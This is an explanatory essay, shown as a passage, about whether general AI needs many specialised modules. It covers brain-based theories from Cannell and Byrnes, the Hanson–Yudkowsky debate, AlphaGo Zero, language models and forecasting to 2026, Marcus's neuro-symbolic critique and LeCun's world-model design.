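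He also suggests that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, coordinate the parts by learning to open and close the connections between areas of cortex. In his simplest version, 100 areas have 100 × 100, or 10,000, possible connections, and a controller in which the switch for each connection could influence every other switch would need 100 million links. A brain could accommodate that many, though he isn't sure the basal ganglia work like this. If they do, the coordination of the modules is itself learned, and an engineer would not have to write its rules.

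The first critic to reply to Cannell's essay listed observations that universal learning doesn't seem to explain. Specialised regions appear in the same places across people and even across species. Damage to one of them can cause a lasting disability, such as face blindness. Many young mammals are capable of complicated behaviour soon after birth. The critic thought a general learner might exist only as an inefficient fallback for when the specialised modules fail. Cannell answered that damaging hardware also damages the software it holds, so these disabilities don't show which theory is right. He explained the newborns' abilities by arguing that small, short-lived animals have less time to learn and so rely more on older parts of the brain.

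These answers are reasonable, but he went on to call the evidence from ferrets and blind people decisive against evolved modularity in the cortex. That evidence rules out only a strong version, in which each area contains complex circuits suited to one task alone. Carruthers, who thinks that many modules are themselves learning systems, could accept nearly all of it. Cannell's figure of 99.999 per cent for culture's share of the adult mind is an estimate, not a measurement.

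Cannell partly credits Hanson for his conclusion about AI. He thought the success of neural networks supported Hanson in his debate with Yudkowsky, since it suggested that a mind's content matters more than its architecture. Hanson expected people to build that content tool by tool, but Cannell assumed that a learning machine would get it from data. He concluded that general AI "could be surprisingly close" and might arrive once networks were about as large as the brain. In 2015 a single graphics chip could train a network with about ten billion connections, a ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain.

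### A cortex that learns and a brainstem that steers

Byrnes proposes that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless to the animal until that part has learned something. This part includes the cortex, the striatum (most of the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from birth and contains specific instincts.

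Learning from scratch is different from starting as a blank slate, because the genome still supplies the rules for learning, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. In principle, the cortex could have 50,000 different learning rules and still count as learning from scratch. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the same division between what is inherited and what is learned, and compares the newborn cortex to a neural network before training.

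*Two Subsystems* (Byrnes, revised 2026) explains why a brain would need both parts. A mouse runs when a dark shape grows larger overhead because a circuit in its brainstem connects a detector for such shapes directly to the escape response. The genome could not have attached this reflex to the visual cortex because, although the cortex might learn to recognise approaching birds, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so. The brainstem therefore has its own simpler visual system. The brainstem also steers learning by rewarding some outcomes and directing attention. Evidence from newborns suggests that the human brainstem turns their gaze towards faces, and the cortex could then learn to tell people apart.

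This hypothesis explains a good deal of the evidence on both sides, including the skills of newborn animals, but it is hard to test. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, so even very early abilities may be learned, and researchers often can't tell which part of the brain produces a baby's behaviour. Byrnes also cites cells in the cerebellum and elsewhere that seem to mix their inputs at random, so that later cells have to learn what the mixtures mean. But he says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the mind. That gives others less reason to share his confidence. He names Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby among those who would probably disagree.

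Byrnes's division bears on the many-modules argument because he thinks most of the complexity in an adult brain is learned, and that a learning method is far simpler than what it learns. He therefore rejects the common claim that AI modelled on the brain must be centuries away because the brain is so complicated. An engineer could also leave out many of the instincts, since he thinks a machine would need something like curiosity and perhaps an inborn interest in language, but not hunger, disgust or a fear of spiders. The part of the brain that most resembles Minsky's collection of kludges would then be largely optional for general intelligence, though Byrnes thinks a machine without human social instincts would be dangerous.

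### A simple core that nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that large language models don't have it. His main evidence is the cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that all run roughly the same learning method. The design fits in a small genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. There are dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but none has led to a program that can do the same.

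He thinks that once researchers understand this method well enough for it to do impressive intellectual work, they could reach superintelligence with zero to 30 more person-years of effort. He also guesses that training such a system would take about the computing power of one gaming graphics card. Both estimates depend heavily on his opinions about how the brain computes. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* objects that a simple core can still take a long time to turn into a working system. A 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern language model works, yet developing one took many years of research.

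Byrnes expects language models to help with the search only as ordinary research tools do. He argues that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, citing wheels on suitcases and the framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others used to end decades of confusion about how to infer causes. He concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare when the potential profits are very large.

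This view can make general AI look near, because one main discovery is missing and the brain proves that there is something to discover, or far off, because nobody can measure progress towards an insight. Decades of neuroscience have not produced this one. Another reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that anyone who thinks language models will stall has no good reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Byrnes expects superintelligence modelled on the brain in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take less time or more.

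One would expect such a wide range if everything depends on a single discovery. The number of specialised regions in the adult brain does not affect when someone makes that discovery.

Byrnes says billions of dollars have already gone into the search. More money may raise the yearly chance of a discovery, but nobody knows by how much. If language models reach general intelligence first, when it arrives won't depend on when anyone works out how the cortex learns.

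## How AlphaGo Zero and large language models changed the debate

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had few capable machines to argue about. In October 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned the board game Go without human examples. Within days Yudkowsky called it evidence for his side, but Hanson thought it was hardly evidence at all.

### What DeepMind took out

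The first AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had several parts. One neural network, trained at first on games between strong human players, suggested good moves, and another estimated who was winning. A search procedure used both networks to look ahead, and it also played many games to the end with quick, partly random moves. Programmers gave the networks some features of the position that Go players care about, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones.

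AlphaGo Zero used no human games, hand-made features or quick playouts, and it had one network instead of two. It started with the rules and played random moves. Before each move, it used the network to search through possible continuations, and the move it preferred after searching was usually better than the network's first guess. Training then brought the network's first guess closer to the search result and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result of the game. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated over millions of games.

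After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It played on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, but learning took far more hardware. During training it played about 4.9 million games against itself, at roughly 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is some 390 million seconds of play, equivalent to about 1,500 such machines running for the full three days.

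### Yudkowsky's reading

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky was impressed by how much human knowledge the program could do without. Go players had built up opening sequences and tactics over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better. As he understood Hanson's theory, accumulated knowledge of this kind was supposed to stop AI from improving quickly in many fields at once. Hanson also expected each AI developer to depend on components from many other companies, but DeepMind had needed little beyond Google's chips and its own skill in using published ideas.

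Yudkowsky was also struck by how fast Go programs improved. In about two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without an AI redesigning itself. He admitted that he would not have predicted this, because it was more extreme than his own position.

One objection to generalising from AlphaGo Zero is that Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board and someone always wins, so a program can practise against itself without needing any outside facts. Yudkowsky replied that human players had the same advantages and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He argued that anyone who still expected slow progress had to assume that the wider world contains vital facts that even a very fast thinker can't learn quickly. He suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against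 it, but he did not name a result that would count against his own view.

The objection is stronger than he allowed, because a Go program, unlike a chemist, gets unlimited practice with instant, perfect feedback. DeepMind soon used almost the same program to master chess and the Japanese game shogi, but messier games needed more human help. For StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see most of the map, DeepMind started the training on human games. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complicated video game, learned by playing itself, but people designed intermediate rewards to guide it. Both still needed much less human help than a separate program for each skill would have taken.

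### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool. Computer scientists already had general tools that beat people at narrow jobs, such as methods for sorting lists, or linear regression, which makes predictions by fitting a line to data. He thought DeepMind deserved praise for adding one, but he doubted it was the last tool general AI would need, or even close to the last. When a reader pressed him, he likened the result to going from N simple general tools to N + 1.

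He accepted that architecture can matter a lot inside a simple tool. But in his experience, broad systems combine simple tools in such complicated ways that managing the complexity becomes the main problem. The best evidence would therefore be how complex the strongest broad systems are. The human brain was arguably one such system, and he expected artificial ones to provide more evidence once they existed. He conceded that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

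Another reader made the good objection that AlphaGo Zero did more than add one tool to the existing set. DeepMind had removed complicated details from a working system, and the system had improved. Hanson's N + 1 adds the new tool without subtracting the ones it makes unnecessary. If new tools keep replacing several old ones each, the number of tools that general AI needs could fall.

A supporter of Hanson's said two findings would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. One was a firm scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform. The other was a long run of AI systems that became more capable without becoming more complex, of which AlphaGo Zero might be the first.

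By 2019 Hanson was willing to call AlphaGo a "lump", meaning a bigger jump than steady progress would produce. But he told AI Impacts that it was no lumpier than other advances in the previous 70 years of computing, and that impressive demonstrations had also set off earlier AI booms. In the 1960s some people thought a machine that could play chess would be able to do anything. He expected that experienced researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier, and said he would be very surprised if one with broad experience told him AI was almost there. He said his view would be influenced by large gains from new architectures, and by important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates. He also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of AI progress.

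### The bitter lesson and GPT-3

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years, AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods that could use ever more computing power eventually did better. He meant search and learning, which AlphaGo Zero combined. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

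This comes close to denying premise 2 of the many-modules argument, the claim that no single method supplies most of the parts. However, most of his examples were narrow tasks, and researchers had still trained a separate system for each of those tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do a broader range of tasks than AlphaGo Zero. It had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, but nearly the same design. Given a few examples in its instructions, it could translate, answer factual questions and do simple arithmetic, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for any of these tasks. Hanson had expected engineers to train systems for many specific fields, and Yudkowsky later said that, on Hanson's view, something like GPT-3 should not have existed. He added that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and more general abilities than even he had argued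 for.

Language models only partly fit the lesson of AlphaGo Zero, though. They use a general learning method and enormous computing power, as Sutton recommended, but they learn mainly from what people have written. GPT-3 got its breadth by absorbing as much human knowledge as possible, even though AlphaGo Zero had shown that a machine could do without it in one game. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that language models were a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

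### Short code and billions of numbers

Language models are the best candidates so far for the broad artificial systems Hanson was waiting for. A single model can write programs, translate letters, explain a contract and discuss a medical scan, though it does some of these much better than others. The complexity of such a system depends on whether one looks at the code or the weights.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy has published a program that trains a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model. Its main files total about 600 lines, or 24 kilobytes at 40 characters a line. GPT-3 has much the same design, and its weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 15 million times as much. This comparison somewhat understates the amount of code needed, because the short program relies on large software libraries and training the biggest models across thousands of chips takes far more code, but the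 weights are still vastly larger than anything the programmers wrote.

In the terms of the 2008 debate, the design is architecture and most of what the weights hold is content. Hanson can say that the first broad artificial systems are extremely complex, as he predicted, and that nearly all of the complexity is content. Yudkowsky can say that a fairly simple design was enough to produce it. They are both right, but the many-modules argument requires people to work separately on each part, and training produced most of the complexity in these systems. The brain raises the same problem for the argument, since a small genome produces a very complicated adult cortex.

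People still do a great deal of work on these models. Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2 credits 18 people with work on the data, fewer with work on the architecture, and more with work on the computing infrastructure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 because of a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. This sounds like Hanson's picture of progress by many small steps. A critic of that picture predicted in 2023 that someone would match GPT-4 within two or three years using very simple code and at most two new ideas. Meta came fairly close in 2024 with its largest Llama 3.1 model, which had a standard design. The company attributed its gains mainly to better data and greater scale.

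Even if progress does consist of many small improvements, they differ from Hanson's modules because a single improvement can help with many tasks. Cleaner data or a more stable training run tends to help a model with law, chemistry and French at the same time, so the number of improvements doesn't grow with the number of things the system can do.

### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a reviewer went through about 700 pages of the debate and its sequels, which ran from 2008 to 2013, and picked out predictions that could by then be judged. For each, he asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by the outcome. The table gives his verdicts. An emulation here is a detailed scan of a human brain that runs as software.

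| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, the hand-written store of common sense, promising? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Would emulations or other AI come first? | Emulations, slightly more likely | Other AI | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, as designs converged | Hardly | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one system help others? | Yes | Hardly | Hanson |
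| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |
| How many insights were missing? | A great many, mostly small | About ten, perhaps one or two | Unclear |

He concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though someone who gave enough weight to Cyc could call it a draw.

The question of computing power bears most directly on when general machine intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. But deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that was practical to train at its size because its inventors used graphics chips. For the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Nobody has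 trained anything like GPT-4 on a desktop computer, though some readers made reasonable points in Yudkowsky's defence. They argued that researchers in 2008 might have got a long way with their machines if they had had the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and pointed out that running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. If computing power was the main obstacle for much of this period, the pace of progress depended heavily on the price and supply of chips, which can't be predicted from the number of modules in a mind.

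Readers disagreed more sharply about whether AI systems can share what they learn. The reviewer pointed out that engineers routinely adapt a trained network to new tasks, join language models to vision models, and sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Others answered that averaging works only for networks that shared their early training, that two separately trained language models can't simply exchange what they know, and that companies usually train each new model from scratch. One reader compared the predictions to astrology, complaining that they were too vague if people still can't agree who was right after the facts are in.

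Several of these predictions were about whether one project could get ahead of the rest of the world, so the overall score is a poor guide to the many-modules argument. The most relevant rows are Cyc, which Hanson lost, and the number of missing insights, which the reviewer left open. A critic of Yudkowsky's forecasting record, who separated the issues better, thought Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and "overly bullish" about the importance of lots of different modules, but closer to the truth than Yudkowsky in treating computing power and content as central.

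### Agents and mathematics in 2026

In October 2025 many people in the industry thought that AI agents would remain unreliable until someone made a major architectural advance, such as a way for models to keep learning after training. Karpathy called the agents of the time "slop" and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that, as far as he could tell, nobody had removed any of the supposed obstacles. Companies had used more data, computing power and reinforcement learning, and the models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long task.

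A small change in reliability can make a large difference to long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't recover from errors, will finish a task of 100 steps 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish 90 per cent of the time. Users may think the system has gained a new ability when it has only become more accurate.

This is evidence against the idea that every obvious gap in a machine's abilities needs a separate part to fill it. Wiblin sets out its limits. The companies had concentrated on coding, where a computer can check many of the results automatically, and progress on messier work was harder to measure. Researchers at METR, a group that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, use the rule of thumb that when agents succeed half the time on tasks of a given length, they always complete about a third of those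 tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest.

AI's progress in mathematics, another field in which computers can check much of the work, surprised nearly everyone. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. *AI #189*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics and to many others, using an average of about three hours of computing per question.

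Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who had predicted such progress. When Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd himself had estimated a 7 per cent chance of it by December 2027.

Hanson could fairly reply that mathematics is a small part of human work. In July 2026 Wiblin found that models still struggled with complicated real-world jobs, such as running a café or shop and dealing with its staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Even so, solving many different open problems is a much broader achievement than mastering one board game.

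### The forecasting record

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still predicted too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

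Some forecasts were too low, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different set and found the median roughly right on most tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7 per cent, though the one for Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, was 20 points too low. People who followed the field closely could evidently predict a year ahead reasonably well. But these tests have clear answers, and predicting a score on one is easier than predicting general AI.

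One of Todd's explanations for his errors also applies to Hanson's survey of past progress. Todd had not appreciated that when a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. A field that has covered 5 per cent of the distance may therefore be only four doublings away from 80 per cent. Hanson does not account for this possibility because he assumes a constant rate of progress.

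Much less has happened by the measure Hanson himself suggested, the automation of jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, compared American workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. It found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

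But employment may be slow to reflect the arrival of general AI. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) describes a survey that asked economists to imagine AI outperforming the best humans at research, coding and leadership by 2030. Even then, they expected 55 per cent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with about 61 per cent today. If they are right, employment would be a poor measure of whether general AI had arrived. Schubert suspects that they had not fully taken in the scenario, in which case employment might be a better measure than their answers imply.

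Schubert argues that the burden of proof has moved to people who expect human-level AI to take a very long time, who must now explain why rapid growth in AI's abilities and revenue will slow dramatically. He accepts that technical obstacles or political decisions could slow it that much. One critic replied that narrow but useful products could bring in the same revenue, and that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it. That warning about trends is sound, and it applies equally to Hanson, whose estimate of a century or more extended a past rate of progress.

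Hanson's figure of at least a century is best treated as a view from 2019, since he may have changed his mind. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that emulations were "a bit more likely" than language-model systems to reach human level first, which still gave language models a serious chance. In September and October 2026 he was blogging mostly about how cultures change. One post is titled *Don't Other AIs*, but none of the titles mentions when general AI might arrive.

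How wrong that figure now looks depends on how far AI has come since his first estimate in 2012. In the earlier example of 100 discoveries with an average wait of two years each, 14 years would bring about seven. If AI has covered a tenth of the distance since 2012, the example is still plausible, because the chance of ten or more discoveries is about one in six. If AI has covered a quarter, the example is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of 25 or more is about one in ten million. Nobody can measure the fraction, but a tenth looks low for a period that began with programs struggling to label photographs and ended with AI solving long-standing open problems in mathematics.

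The survey behind Hanson's estimate also treated language processing, knowledge representation and analogical reasoning as separate fields, each with its own rate of progress. Language models have since advanced all three with one training method. General AI could still be a century away if some remaining obstacle, such as learning continually from experience, proves extremely hard. But a forecaster who expects this now has to argue that the obstacle is that hard, and can no longer derive the date by averaging past rates of progress in separate fields.

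## The claim that general intelligence needs a designed set of parts

Several critics of language models argue that one large network trained on data is the wrong kind of system for general intelligence, and that more data and computing power can't make up for parts its designers left out. Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus think the missing part is machinery for handling symbols. Yann LeCun, who helped invent deep learning, wants separate modules arranged around a model of the physical world. Chang Liu, in a 2025 paper, bases the argument on the architecture of neural networks in general.

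### Rules, variables and individuals

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to give the past tense of English verbs. It learned many regular and irregular verbs, although nobody gave it a rule. Two years later Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out that it made mistakes no child would make, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". People add "-ed" to almost any new verb, whatever it sounds like. Pinker and Prince took this as evidence that people use a rule with a variable in it, a blank that any verb can fill.

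Marcus later described a simpler case. He trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it output 1110.

The training rule explains why. After each example, a weight changes by Δw = ηδx, where x is the input through that connection, δ is the error passed back to the unit that receives it, and η is a small constant that sets the learning speed. Every training number ended in 0, so x was always 0 for the last digit, and the weights on the connections from it never changed. The unit that produced the last digit of the answer also learned to output 0 every time. Training on more even numbers would therefore not have taught this network to copy a final 1.

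Pinker and Marcus also argued that generic networks have trouble representing individual objects. If one of two identical cups cracks, a person knows that the other is still intact. A network that represents a cup only by its features has no way to tell the two apart.

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had made a related argument in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because people build the meanings of sentences from reusable parts. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes their argument as a dilemma. Either neural networks can't do this, and are poor models of the mind, or they do it by implementing a system of symbols, in which case psychologists still need a theory of symbols. Researchers can test the first possibility. The second may be a problem for psychologists, but it would help engineers, because a network that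 learns to implement symbols in training doesn't need anyone to build them in.

Marcus thought engineers would have to build in some of the parts. In 2018 he listed ten things a learning machine should start with, including operations on variables and ways to represent objects, causes, places and individuals that persist over time. The list is demanding, but ten is far fewer than the thousands of modules Hanson had in mind.

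*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) identifies a weakness in arguments of this type. One kind of network failing at a task doesn't show that only a classical symbol system can do it, because a different network might succeed. The copying network failed because each digit had its own weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying a 1 in the first position can carry over to the last. It might still learn, however, that the last digit is always 0. Marcus could fairly say that sharing the weights builds in part of the rule, but the designers made that choice once, and it helps with every kind of text.

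### Which failures lasted

In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus recalls writing in 2012 that deep learning techniques had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". As a prediction of what such systems could do, this has failed. Language models now inflect invented verbs, keep track of identical cups in a story, and do mathematics at a very high level.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, general-purpose models have outscored earlier specialised systems without needing them as components. According to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two specialised theorem-proving systems, scored 28 out of 42 in 2024, enough for a silver medal. A year later, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini scored 35, a gold-medal mark, working entirely in ordinary language.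 OpenAI's model got the same score. In 2026, several general-purpose models scored the full 42.

Language models have had more lasting trouble with long, exact procedures. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) cite a 2025 study by Apple researchers as evidence that language models struggle with such procedures. But failure on a tall stack doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, a model that can't undo mistakes will finish ten discs only 36 per cent of the time, and most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

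A robot experiment is better evidence for Marcus's view, because it compared two designs on the same puzzle. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that Timothy Duggan and colleagues tested a system that combined a neural network with symbolic planning. It succeeded 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for a purely neural system, and used nearly 100 times less energy. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this sort of task, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task requires.

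Other complaints are harder to assess. Marcus cites a review from Caltech and Stanford that found many kinds of reasoning failure in language models, including those sold as "reasoning" models. Such a list shows that the failures happen, but not how often, or whether the next model will share them. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still don't combine familiar parts as systematically as people do. That may be true, but by November 2026 a language model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

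### Who gets the credit for code and proof checkers

A language model that can run programs can write about ten lines of code that solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs, so it doesn't need to make the 1,023 moves for ten discs by itself. Marcus counts this as a success for his side, since the code does exact operations on variables. He and Vaishak Belle call such combinations of model and program neuro-symbolic. Another example is AlphaProof, in which a language model proposes proof steps and a proof-checking program called Lean tests them.

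In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus applies the same reading to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He describes leaked source code with a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points. He thinks Minsky and Simon would have recognised it as classical AI. He calls it a "massive vindication" and says Claude Code is better because of this design, not because of scaling.

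The leaked code shows that Anthropic's engineers wanted exact rules around the model, but not how much of the agent's ability comes from those rules. Word processors also contain many if-then rules, and nobody considers them intelligent. Someone could test the rules' contribution by running an older language model in the new program and the new model in an older program, then seeing which change reduces performance more. Marcus's reading also depends on what counts as symbolic AI. Belle and Marcus concede in a footnote that it is debatable whether adding an interpreter for Python, an ordinary programming language, counts in the same way as adding a dedicated logic solver.

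In mathematics the division of labour is clearer. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" AI models that find proofs with Lean's checker, which reads them literally. For the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the checker confirmed them. Without the checker, nobody could have trusted a proof of that length. But a checker can only accept or reject a proof that a person or model has already produced. In August 2026, Claude found a lesser result related to the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the work up as a paper and suggested that a human number theorist check it. The company's staff and Claude produced the Lean version in parallel.

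Symbolic tools may also have helped earlier, by marking answers during training. So Marcus has a good case that exact, rule-following programs make networks much more reliable. His case that designers must put symbols inside the mind is weaker, because the language models that use these tools also write the programs, and engineers only have to supply a code interpreter once for it to help with arithmetic, puzzles, statistics and much else.

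### LeCun's six modules

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out his six-module design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022).

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to suit the current task |
| Perception | Turns signals from the sensors into an estimate of the present state of the world |
| World model | Fills in what perception missed and predicts how the state will change after a given action |
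| Cost | Measures how bad a state is, using fixed built-in drives and a learned "critic" that predicts later costs |
| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for a sequence with a low total cost |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs |

Suppose a robot with this design has to carry a full cup of coffee to a table. The configurator directs perception to the cup and the obstacles on the way, and makes spilling count heavily in the cost. Perception then estimates the present state, s₀, including where the cup is and how full. The actor proposes a series of actions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. From s₀ and a₀ the world model predicts the next state, s₁, from s₁ and a₁ it predicts s₂, and it continues in this way to the end of the plan. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states:

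F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + ... + C(s_T)

where T is the number of steps in the plan.

Suppose each second of carrying adds 1 to F and a spill adds 20. At full speed the walk takes four seconds, but the world model predicts a spill, so F is 24. At a slower pace it takes seven seconds with no spill, so F is 7. The actor doesn't have to try every pace. If the predictions and F vary smoothly with the actions, the machine can calculate how a small change in each action would alter F, and adjust all the actions together. Training uses the same method to adjust a network's weights, which stay fixed here.

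The robot carries out the first action or two, then looks again and makes a new plan, in case someone has moved a chair. Short-term memory keeps the states and their costs, which later help to train the critic. If the cup were empty, the world model would predict no spill, the fast walk would have a cost of only 4, and the robot would hurry without needing a separate rule for empty cups.

The designers permanently fix the content of only one part, the set of built-in drives, and the rest can learn. In this respect the design resembles Byrnes's picture of a cortex that learns and a brainstem that steers it. It gives little support to the idea that engineers must build a mind one ability at a time.

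Much of the difficulty may lie in the configurator. LeCun left open how it would learn to break a complicated task into smaller goals. It would also have to direct attention to what is relevant, and Fodor believed nobody understood how minds decide that. This problem could remain unsolved even if the other five modules worked well.

### What the programme has produced

Most published progress has been on perception and the world model. LeCun's method for training them is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of what will happen next instead of every detail, so a model watching a tree in the wind could predict that the branches will sway without predicting the position of each leaf. However, the summary may leave out something important.

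Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a theorem about this risk that David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero released in May 2026. Under the theorem's conditions, a version called LeJEPA recovers the real quantities behind the data it receives, such as an object's position and speed. It may mix them, much as turning a map mixes north with east, but it doesn't lose them. A plan made with the recovered quantities is as good as one made with the true ones. The main condition is that the hidden quantities follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Within the class of worlds the theorem covers, the guarantee holds for no other distribution.

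The researchers also tested LeJEPA on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training images covered the arm's possible positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This is a difficulty for LeCun's larger plan, because a machine that pursues goals will spend most of its time in a narrow range of situations. It may have to explore deliberately to learn a good world model. A second paper from his group, a benchmark released within days of the first, found that current world models are brittle.

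LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue the approach. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* quotes AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that the company starts with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months. In September 2026, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* said AMI reveals little about its progress. AMI could therefore be further ahead than its papers suggest, but outsiders have little reason to assume so.

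### LeCun on language models

LeCun says language models are becoming really good at writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He objects that they predict words without a grounding in the physical world and keep no lasting memory of what happens to them. He was still calling them a dead end in July 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

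The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not change his mind. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that two days after the announcement, he wrote that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person can. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. People replied that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

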